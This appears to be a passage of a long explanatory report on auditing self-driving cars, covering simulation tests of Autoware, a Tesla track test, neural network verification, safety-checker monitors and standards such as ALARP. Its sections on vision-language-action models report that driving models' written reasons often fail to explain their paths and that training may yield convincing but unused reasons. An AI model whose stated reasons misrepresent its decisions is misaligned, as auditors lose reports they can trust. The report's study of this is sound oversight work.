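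The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, as long as *p* describes real traffic correctly and the altered traffic still allows every kind of trip that could end in a crash. If drivers run red lights three times as often as the tester thought, the true crash rate in the example is 0.6 per million miles. An event that the simulator can't produce will never affect the result.

The estimate can also miss crashes the tester didn't expect. Suppose that during the same 100,000 miles the car brakes for a shadow and gets hit from behind. The tester hadn't made that event more frequent, so the crash has a weight of about 1 and adds 10 crashes per million miles to the estimate, fifty times as much as the 20 red-light crashes combined. Even if no such crash happens, 100,000 miles can rule out only rates above about 30 per million miles for crashes the tester didn't make more frequent. So 0.2 per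 million miles is a fairly precise estimate for red-light crashes, but the overall crash rate could be much higher. An auditor should therefore ask which events the tester made more frequent.

Liu and colleagues have the simulator generate test situations as it runs, instead of relying on a list written in advance. At each moment, it calculates the natural probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies it by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes the most dangerous vehicle's risky manoeuvres more likely, while the rest drive normally. But the testers treat the car being tested as a black box, so the simulator estimates the chance of a crash from a model of human driving. It therefore concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a human driver, and software may have trouble in different ones.

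### The University of Michigan's test

In October 2026 the Michigan team published results from applying both methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. They tested it in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. The ODD covered city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather.

The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam. It covers the 14 skills in 783 test cases, and the team ran each case three times because neither the software nor the test system behaves identically every time. One collision in any run fails the skill, and one failed skill fails the car. Autoware passed six skills and failed these eight:

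| Failed skill | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
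| Responding to a vehicle turning right in front of it | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

Autoware passed the tests for cut-ins, following another car, vehicles drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at crosswalks, partly blocked lanes and traffic lights. It avoided the pedestrian in all 150 runs at a crosswalk, but hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs elsewhere. The choice of scenarios matters a lot because a test with only the crosswalk scenario would have passed Autoware on pedestrians.

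A pass is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Autoware completed all 108 cut-in runs without a collision, but even if the runs were independent, that would rule out only collision rates above about 3% for cut-ins of this difficulty. A pass can also include a near miss. In six of the crosswalk runs, the car entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. Liu and colleagues sensibly grade the car's caution separately.

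In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives whole laps of Mcity on a route that includes roundabouts, intersections with traffic lights, and a main road. The traffic varies each time, and the simulator uses importance sampling to make dangerous encounters more frequent. Over about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average human driver's rate of about 3 crashes per million miles.

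The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Autoware figure includes bumps at under 5 mph, many of which would never be recorded as crashes if a human had been driving. But even if only a fifth of Autoware's crashes counted, roughly the share of robotaxi crashes that IIHS kept, its rate would still be about 200 times the human rate.

The study shows that the method can recognise a very bad driving system, but it is still unknown whether it can distinguish a decent one from an excellent one. Researchers could find out by running the test on cars with a long road record and checking whether it predicts their crash rates. The result is not evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can easily get it, and they accept that it may not match systems like Waymo's.

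The laps also revealed specific faults. In one roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck when another vehicle edged into its path, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The first test doesn't account for abrupt failures like this because it treats nearby cases as alike. The team reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

Autoware also didn't slow down for aggressive drivers who were about to take its right of way. It stopped at a green light to let through a car that faced a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already mentioned this last limitation, so a developer may already know about a danger that an outside tester has just discovered. An auditor can save time by asking for the developer's list of known faults before starting.

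### Ten passes for a Tesla

The team also tested two real cars at Mcity. One, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove on the track among virtual cars. Its crashes were similar to those in the simulation.

The other was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla sold as driver assistance requiring human supervision. The team tested how it responded to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a child crossing the road outside a crosswalk, using dummies on low robotic platforms that the car could safely drive over. The Tesla passed all five cases of each.

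Ten passes are some evidence of competence. A car that failed half of such cases would have about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row. But one that failed a quarter would have a 6% chance, so the result can't rule out a failure rate that would be alarming on a real street. The Tesla's tests covered only two of the 14 skills, at about 20 mph. Autoware did badly on both in simulation, but the speeds and conditions were different, so ranking the two systems on these results would be unfair.

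Liu and colleagues say they wanted to check whether the method works on a real track, and it does. All they needed from Tesla was a car, and they attached a positioning device to it. An outside auditor could therefore run such tests without the manufacturer's cooperation.

### When can an auditor trust the simulator?

Before testing Autoware, the Michigan team compared their simulator with real crash data. With only simulated human drivers, it produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, while Michigan's real rate was 3.00. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to the real one in Ann Arbor.

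This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team tuned the simulator to produce it. Simulated drivers crash because they make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. Liu and colleagues explain that the team adjusted how often drivers made each kind of mistake, over several rounds, until the simulated crashes resembled the real ones. A better check would be to have the simulator predict data the team hadn't used for tuning, such as crashes in another city or a later year.

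The match still suggests that the simulated drivers create about the right amount of danger for one another, which importance sampling requires to give the right answer. The match is weaker evidence of how people behave around a self-driving car. If a self-driving car stops at a green light, the driver behind it might honk, swerve around it or run into it, and a model based on traffic among humans may get this wrong.

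The match has no bearing on cameras and other sensors, because the team bypassed them and gave Autoware the exact position of every object. Its 3.01 crashes per thousand miles therefore exclude any crash caused by failing to detect an object, and the real rate could well be higher.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on the conclusion it is used to support. If this one overstated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a human. But if a developer claimed that its car crashed a fifth as often as a human, and its simulator understated the crash rate tenfold, the car would actually crash twice as often as a human.

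Under the new UN rules, simulation tools must meet credibility criteria. The EU's 2022 regulation takes a similar approach, under which the assessor examines five properties of the tools:

- *Capability* is what the tools can model, and the risks of relying on them.
- *Accuracy* is how closely they reproduce real data.
- *Correctness* is whether their data and algorithms are sound.
- *Usability* covers the training and experience that the people running them need.
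- *Fitness for purpose* is whether they suit the car's ODD and the assessment at hand.

The last of these matters most, because a simulator that is credible for one claim can be useless for another. The Michigan simulator might support a claim about how a car plans its way through a roundabout, but it could not support a claim that the car detects pedestrians at night. The weakness of the criteria is that they leave the manufacturer to propose how close a match is enough and the assessor to judge whether that is reasonable.

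Simulating sensors is harder than simulating traffic. The simulator has to reproduce glare, wet paint and the way lidar reflects off a dark coat, and errors too small for a person to notice can change what the software detects. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the biggest challenges in this kind of testing. They suggest that new sensor simulators and "world models", AI systems that generate realistic scenes, could narrow the gap, but say more research is needed.

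An auditor can test a sensor simulator by recording a real drive, rebuilding it in the simulator and running the same detection software on both versions. The software should miss the same pedestrians in both. In an invented example, it misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real recording and 50 in the simulated one, but only 10 of them are the same people. The simulator reproduces the miss rate exactly but reveals only 10 of the 50 pedestrians the real car would miss. An engineer who used it to find and fix dangerous cases would spend most of the time on pedestrians the software detects in the real recording.

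### Training for the test

If a test is public, developers can train their software to pass it. The Michigan competency test looks vulnerable because its scenarios are published, and in the cut-in scenario the other car always follows the same smooth curve at a constant speed. Software could learn to handle that curve perfectly and still do badly when a real driver hesitates halfway.

Liu and colleagues reply that the traffic in their second test varies randomly from lap to lap, which makes the test harder to game. This guards well against memorising, but less well against a developer who downloads the open-source simulator and trains its software there for millions of laps. That training teaches the software to drive if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, but if they have quirks, the software may learn to exploit those instead. For example, it might learn to push into gaps because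 simulated drivers always brake, even though real drivers sometimes don't.

Some training for the test is useful. A developer who sees that Autoware hit 79% of pedestrians away from crosswalks, and makes sure its own car doesn't, has probably made that car safer. But such training is a problem when it improves the score more than the driving. An auditor can detect this by keeping some test cases secret and comparing the car's results on secret and public cases. A large gap means the developer has trained for the public ones.

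Secret tests are hard to reuse, though. A manufacturer that fails one will reasonably want to know why, and once the auditor explains, the case is no longer secret. So the auditor needs a steady supply of new cases. Recent incidents are a good source, since they are realistic and the developer didn't choose them. For example, the layouts of the closures that Waymo's cars entered in the autumn would make a good test for every other company planning to drive on freeways.

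### Rare dangers and ordinary roads

Most of these methods concentrate on rare and difficult events, which might be a mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They argue that testers should therefore examine basic competence as well as extreme cases. Autoware's results support this argument, since turning right is a routine manoeuvre.

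But the figure doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe, because most driving happens in ordinary ones. Suppose 99% of miles are ordinary and 90% of crashes happen there. The other 1% of miles account for 10% of the crashes, so each of those miles is about 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. IIHS also seldom judged the Waymo to be the main contributor to a crash, so a crash in ordinary conditions isn't necessarily the self-driving car's mistake.

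An auditor therefore needs to test ordinary situations, because they happen so often, and rare ones, because each is more dangerous and the road record contains so few of them. The two aren't always easy to tell apart. For example, a human driver would have seen nothing unusual in the roundabout where Autoware got stuck.

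## Can an auditor inspect driving software that was learned from data?

The cause of Autoware's needless stop at a green light was easy to find because it lay in a single piece of software, the one that predicts what other cars will do. Conventional software review depends on being able to locate causes like this. The reviewer starts from a written requirement, such as "beside parked cars in rain, the car drives no faster than 30 km/h", finds the code that implements it, and then finds the tests that run that code. Under this practice, which engineers call traceability, each line of code should also lead back to a requirement, so that the software does nothing beyond what was asked for.

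Traceability fails when software learns its behaviour from data. It is reasonable to require that a car detect pedestrians, but nobody has described what a pedestrian looks like in enough detail for a computer to follow. Instead, staff mark the pedestrians in many images, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until a neural network's answers match the marks. A reviewer can open the file of weights but won't find an entry for "pedestrian".

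Learned software can also fail without any malfunction. The network might do every multiplication correctly, on a working computer with a clean camera, and still fail to detect a man carrying a mattress. Engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they have to retrain the network, which can change behaviour that was fine before.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out that ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. They argue that such lists are hardest to make for the end-to-end systems that drive best.

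### Separate modules or one network

A modular system has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. These may be neural networks as opaque as a pure end-to-end network, but an auditor can score how well each one does its job. A pure end-to-end network may output only a path or a steering command.

| Step | What an auditor can check in a modular system | What an auditor can check in a pure end-to-end network |
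|---|---|---|
| Perception | The list of detected objects, against labelled recordings | Nothing, unless the developer adds an extra output |
| Prediction | Each predicted movement, against what the road user did next | Nothing, unless the developer adds an extra output |
| Planning | The path, against the detected objects and the traffic rules | The path, against an independent record of the scene |

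Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task, and Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design a couple of years ago, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, accepts that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult". Supporters of end-to-end designs also argue that errors build up when engineers train each module separately.

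Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's hybrid model. Training adjusts all the parts together, and the parts exchange "embeddings", long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader. But the model also produces a readable description of objects and road layout, which other software can check during the drive.

The readable description gives an auditor much more to work with than a path alone, but it exists alongside the embeddings and doesn't replace them. A planner could ignore a pedestrian who appears in the description, so a correct description doesn't prove that the planner used it.

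Waymo calls pure end-to-end systems a "black box" risk. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since a simpler design could let rivals catch up, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes. But Waymo is right that these systems are harder to inspect. Nobody has published a fair comparison of crash rates that would show whether the system that is easier to inspect is also safer to ride in.

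### ISO/PAS 8800 and the training data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is meant to restore some traceability by treating the data as part of the design. It works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), developers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 can still cover unchanged, then adapt the process for the AI parts.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) outlines the steps for developing an AI component. The developer begins a safety argument and writes safety requirements for the component, then manages the data and builds the model to meet them. The requirements draw on the component's function, its safety duties within the wider system, weaknesses known from operation, and a definition of the "input space", the range of inputs it must handle. For a pedestrian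 detector, that range might cover distance, posture, lighting, weather and how much of the person is visible.

An auditor can compare the training data with this definition. If the definition includes people lying in the road and the data contain only eleven examples, the auditor has found a gap before anyone gets hurt. But the comparison can't reveal a situation that is missing from both the data and the definition.

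Good data also don't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from them. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded situations. Each included camera images, a text description of the car's speed, recent movement and route, and a written explanation of what to do. They then retrained the models with parts of this information missing and scored the planned paths out of 100 over three seconds:

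| Information used in training and testing | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, text description and written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Images and text description | 92.6 |
| Text description only | 92.9 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.6 |

The model without images did as well as the others. A car mostly keeps doing the same thing over three seconds, so the models could score well by extending its recent movement. An auditor who inspected only the images would have found nothing wrong.

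*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. As an invented example, suppose the vehicle may hit one pedestrian per 10 million miles and meets one in its path every 1,000 miles. If every missed pedestrian leads to a collision and nothing else fails, the detector may miss one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 such encounters without a miss. But many misses last a fraction of a second and do no harm, and some collisions happen despite perfect detection, so the true target could be quite different. A pure end-to-end network has no separate detector to which such a target could apply.

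Chen and colleagues, who include a Wayve engineer, accept that developers can't yet justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because no validated standards for such systems exist.

### Results by condition

An auditor can also get direct evidence of weak spots by asking for separate test results for night, rain, distance, or any other condition that might matter. For example, one team trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and then tested it on foreign signs of the same types. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that its accuracy was 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones. Reporting only the German figure would have hidden a serious problem for a launch in China.

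The method depends on choosing the right conditions. As with road miles, splitting the results more finely leaves fewer examples in each group, and an auditor cannot calculate a score for wet roads unless someone recorded whether the road was wet. Measuring differences in detection between groups of people raises the same problems, along with ethical ones. With a pure end-to-end network, the auditor can compare only how the car drives in each condition, which takes many more miles than comparing detections.

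### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

Testers can also check whether small changes to an image alter the network's answer. A search program slightly adjusts the pixels' colours to find a change that makes the network mistake, say, a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If the search finds nothing, the weakness may still exist.

Formal verification aims to close that gap with a mathematical proof. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out, the verifier has to establish that

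for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property *ψ*

The most common property is local robustness, where *X* contains every image within a small distance *ε* of a given image, and *ψ* requires the network to keep its original, correct answer.

Verifiers usually do this by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and that range becomes an input to the next layer. If the final range stays within the safe limit, the proof is complete.

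The calculated range always contains the true range but can be wider. For example, if *a* and *b* are neighbouring pixels that always brighten together, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. The extra width grows through the layers, so a verifier may fail to prove something true. Dividing the inputs into smaller pieces helps but takes more computing time.

The 2026 competition shows the tools' progress. One of its networks has 138 million parameters (mostly weights), though its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved the problem it posed. Networks closer to those in cars had to be made smaller. The competition's object detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its transformers, the type of network behind many recent driving models, have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

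The changes are also tiny. In one set of problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, each colour value may shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for these colour shifts classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the leading verifier proved that 66.0% would stay correct under any such shift. Training the same type of network to tolerate shifts of 8 steps lowered its accuracy to 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%.

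The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an early prototype gave 955. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check. This would also let an auditor rely on a small checking program instead of a large verifier.

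Driving models are far larger. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry summit, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion to run in a car. The compressed model is still about 14 times the size of the 138-million-parameter network, and a proof about the original model would not automatically hold for it.

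### Proving that a car can steer in fog

Size is only part of the problem. A proof about small colour shifts is little evidence of how the software behaves in fog or darkness. Ghalan and colleagues note that a set of shifts large enough to include a night-time image would also include images that no camera could take.

They tried a more realistic set. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph, with one camera and no control over speed. At each of many positions along a road, they took one clear image and one in fog, and blended them:

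*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* [*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)], with *s* between 0 and 1

A verifier then calculated, without any more driving, how far the steering could drift at any value of *s*, from clear air to full fog. The team set a limit using the sideways distance that a constant steering error *δ* produces in *T* seconds, roughly *v*²*T*²*δ*/(2*L*), where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, so with *T* at 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that margin.

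The team did the same for night and low sun, on two roads, and compared the 12 verdicts with simulated drives. On a highway, all six matched. The team had chosen *T* using laps on the same highway, which weakens this evidence, although the verdicts held for a fairly wide range of values. On the other road, with *T* unchanged, four of six matched. In the other two cases, the method did not certify a network that had stayed in its lane. The verification covered fog or darkness that varied from one position to the next, a harder condition than any in the laps.

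The method reportedly found failures between the test cases. For one network on the second road, the average steering error was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at *s* = 0.41, so checking only clear air and full fog would have missed the problem. The evidence for this is thin, because the network left its lane on every lap in full fog, where the calculated error was safely within the limit. A problem in thinner fog can't explain that. Averaging over the whole road may have hidden a large error on one bend.

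No one drove the car in the thinner fog either. The blended images may differ from that fog in ways that affect the network. The team had already abandoned a realistic-looking mathematical model of fog because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog.

A proof can be useful evidence about one narrow property of a small network, such as a steering limit. No published proof comes close to showing that a whole driving system is safe, so an auditor who receives a "verified" network should ask which inputs and which property the proof covers.

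### A checker that can reject the path

If nobody can fully inspect the network that plans the path, a developer can add a safety monitor, or checker, of the kind that Salako and Muhammad studied. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such a monitor, an independent layer that monitors every path the main system proposes. In NVIDIA's design, a conventional system and a reasoning model each propose a path, and another layer picks between them.

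A checker can restore some traceability. Engineers can write a rule such as "never follow a path that comes within a metre of a pedestrian" in code, and a reviewer can trace it to a test. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that links each safety goal to a formal rule, and each rule to a log of the monitor's decisions. The log gives an auditor evidence from real driving if it records the type of each failure.

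But the rule works only if the checker has the pedestrian's correct position, which usually comes from a learned detector. If the checker uses the same detector as the planner, both will miss the same people. To use invented figures, suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once per 100,000 miles, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once per 10 million miles. If they share enough errors that the checker misses half of the planner's dangerous paths, one gets through every 200,000 miles. An auditor should therefore ask how often the checker catches the planner's actual mistakes, not how well it does on a general test.

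Waymo's checker is also AI-based, so it needs the same kinds of examination as the system it checks. Its rules also have to cover the right dangers. A checker that looked only for collisions could have approved the paths that took Waymo's cars between cones into closed lanes, since the gaps were wide enough to drive through. Rejecting a path isn't always safe, because the car then needs another one, and a sudden stop on a freeway can cause a crash.

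### When the car gives its reasons

Some newer driving models, which researchers call vision-language-action models, write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they choose a path. NVIDIA promotes this ability as a major feature of Alpamayo 2 Super. An auditor would like to have a written reason for every decision.

However, the path may not depend on the written reason. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that in some designs, the model produces the text and the path from the same visual information, and neither explicitly relies on the other. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that in earlier Alpamayo models, the part that plans the path receives the written reason along with information from the images and the car's recent movement. It could therefore plan the path without using the reason at all.

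Song and colleagues tested whether a model's driving plan depends on its written reasoning by replacing the decision in that reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The planning score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. In another test, they reversed the sideways direction of the car's recent movement in the text description. In every sample they inspected, the model gave correct reasons for going one way but planned a path the other way. The researchers trained these models themselves, and commercial ones might behave differently.

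Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four existing models. They rewrote each model's reason so that it called for a different action, and measured how far the path moved on average. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, since any change of words might shift the path a little. They also checked whether a model that announced a move to the left or right actually went that way. Three of the models drove through the same set of recorded scenes:

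| Model | Path went the stated way | Average shift after a contradictory reason | Average shift with the cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated action, but contradicting its stated reason changed the path little, and deleting the reason changed it more. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may well produce both the reason and the path. An auditor who checked only whether the two matched would have wrongly concluded that the reason explained the path.

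The Alpamayo models responded more to the content of their reasons, but their stated direction predicted the actual one no better than chance. This result may exaggerate the mismatch, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up further to the right. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and actions weak, which seems slightly overstated for Alpamayo-1.5. The contradictory reason moved the end of its path by about 2.1 metres on average, a large distance on a city street.

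A weak link between a car's written reason and its actions can even be good for safety. If the written reason wrongly states that the road is clear, passengers will want the car to brake anyway, based on its camera images. But if the car can act against its written reason, that reason may not explain what the car did, so developers can't fully have both this protection and reliable explanations.

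Better driving doesn't reliably bring better explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo on 200 samples. Further training often improved the planned path even when the stated reason stayed the same or got worse. Only one person judged the reasons, but a larger comparison had a similar result. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, four did worse than guessing, and models that answered better didn't tend to plan more accurate paths. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate link.

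Training can make a model's stated reasons somewhat more consistent. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for reasons that fitted the scene, one another and the chosen path. Its consistency score was 4% higher than that of the best existing method, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare changes in a scene. They acknowledge that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its path in some other way. Training on these checks also makes them less useful to an auditor, because the model may learn to write more convincing reasons without using those reasons to choose its path.

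Written reasons still have some value in an audit. When Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object named in a model's reason, the new reason never described it as present. So a reason is decent evidence of what the model detected in the images, but much weaker evidence of why the car acted. A reason that omits an obvious pedestrian deserves investigation.

If a developer claims that its car slowed because of a pedestrian, the auditor can ask engineers to remove the pedestrian from the recording, run the model again and see whether the car still slows. They need to edit the recording carefully, since the model could still detect the pedestrian from a shadow left on the road. They also need to repeat the test in many scenes, since the car may have had another good reason to slow down in any one scene.

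## What counts as safe enough, and can a careful human driver be turned into a test?

An auditor who has tested a car and inspected its software still needs a standard for judging the car's safety. Regulators and engineers use four main standards, and a car can meet one but fail another.

| Standard | The car is acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | it causes less harm overall than human drivers would |
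| Absence of unreasonable risk | it poses no danger that society would refuse to accept |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | the company has taken every precaution whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to its benefit |
| Competent and careful human driver | it drives at least as safely as a skilled, attentive person |

### Fewer deaths in total

The main argument for a positive risk balance is that delay leads to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers and could take over a tenth of all driving. Over those miles, human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year and automated cars about 3,200, so each year that a regulator waits for a better car would result in about 800 more deaths.

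This argument is strong once we know the car is safer. But if the car turned out to cause 20% more deaths than human drivers, releasing it a year early would kill 800 more people. So the argument supports a quick but gradual rollout better than releasing every car at once.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, replies that lower total harm is only a starting point. He imagines that automated cars replace all human drivers and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Few people would call those cars safe enough, even though they would save 30,000 lives a year.

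In another of his examples of risk transfer, robotaxis would protect their passengers perfectly but triple US pedestrian deaths, which were about 7,500 in 2022. Total deaths would fall to about 22,500 a year, but 15,000 more pedestrians would die, many of whom could not afford a robotaxi.

Koopman admits that these examples are extreme, but they show that the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. His argument about fairness, that pedestrians would bear a risk for other people's benefit, is stronger than his prediction about what the public will accept, because the public can be wrong.

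He proposes that a car should have to meet several separate requirements, with no credit for doing extra well on one of them. They include a positive risk balance, defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. He also wants regulators to count harm per person as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis could draw passengers away from safer buses and trains.

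Under this approach, a car that might save thousands of lives could be delayed because it fails one requirement. Koopman accepts that, but people who argue against such delays do not. They disagree mostly about values, so more crash data won't resolve the dispute.

His approach also needs more miles of driving, since each group has few deaths and injuries. If an auditor checks 20 groups at the usual 95% confidence, on average one will show a difference by chance, so the auditor should choose the groups in advance.

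### Unreasonable risk and reasonable cost

The standard of "absence of unreasonable risk" works well for identifiable defects. If a car drives into flood water, a regulator can call that risk unreasonable and order a recall, however good the car's average record is. But in American recalls, the regulator generally has to point to a particular fault. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The streets might become more dangerous, but the regulator would have no specific defect on which to base a recall.

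His criticism applies much less to the EU, where a risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher overall than in comparable manual driving. That definition would rule out a fleet of 18-year-olds, at least if the comparison is with drivers of all ages. It would not rule out the car that kills only schoolchildren, because it covers only the overall level of risk, but other EU requirements would, such as the duty to obey traffic rules.

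In a footnote to the 2022 regulation, the European Commission wrote that manufacturers could consider a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the target is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate for human drivers. To demonstrate it at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, five and a half years. The target can therefore guide the design and the safety case, but a company can't prove on the road before launch that its cars meet it.

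None of this gives a company much reason to improve a car that already passes, but ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which comes from British workplace safety law, does. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra sensor would cost £500 per car on a fleet of 10,000 cars and prevent two deaths, and that the government values preventing a death at £2 million. The sensors would cost £5 million and the benefit would be worth £4 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them. Under ALARP the company would probably have to fit them, because £5 million isn't grossly out of proportion to £4 million.

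On its own, ALARP could excuse a dangerous car whose faults are very expensive to fix, so regulators usually combine it with an upper limit on risk. It is also hard to audit, because the company knows far more than the auditor about what a precaution would cost and has a reason to overstate it.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules combine two of these standards. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) shortens this to a "competent" driver, but "careful" matters too, because a competent driver might still follow too closely out of impatience.

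This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. An auditor can also apply it to a single crash by asking whether a good driver would have avoided it. Koopman recommends asking that question instead of who was to blame.

Nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers, because nobody has identified which drivers qualify. A proposed amendment to the UN's guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "competent and careful" as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences. They could use a model of a reference driver, or compare the car's behaviour with what such a driver would do, and the guidance would not treat any one approach as better by default. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but two of them could meet the same legal standard by passing tests of quite different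 difficulty.

### What the model drivers assume

A reference driver model replaces the imagined good driver with a few numbers. The tester simulates a dangerous event in which the model controls the car. If the simulated car avoids the crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, uses this method for Level 3 cars that drive themselves on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the EU's research centre, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to separate crashes the car is expected to prevent from those it isn't. The models cover three types of event: another car cutting in, the car ahead braking, and the car ahead leaving the lane to reveal something in front of it. They therefore set no standard for avoiding a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars.

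In one of the models, the careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the driver lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car slightly, and then brakes increasingly hard, taking 0.6 seconds to reach the maximum of 7.59 metres per second squared.

Other rules assume quite different drivers. In the table below, a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle ahead, and the last column shows how much the gap shrinks before their speeds match.

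| Rule | Who brakes | Delay | Braking (m/s²) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022 regulation, cut-ins | The automated car | 0.1 s, then 0.3 s to reach full braking | 6 | 10.8 m |
| UN Regulation No. 157, cut-ins | The automated car | 0.35 s | 6 | 11.8 m |
| UN Regulation No. 157, careful driver | A human in its place | 1.15 s, then 0.6 s to reach full braking | 7.59 | 21.0 m |
| UN Regulation No. 171, lane changes | The driver behind | 1.4 s | 3 | 30.7 m |
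| EU 2022 regulation, merging | A driver with right of way | 1.5 s | 3 | 31.7 m |

The last two rows describe slow, gentle drivers because those rows set how much room an automated or assisted car must leave so that other people don't have to brake hard. According to *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), Regulation No. 171, a rule for driver assistance, adds a one-second gap to the distance in the table.

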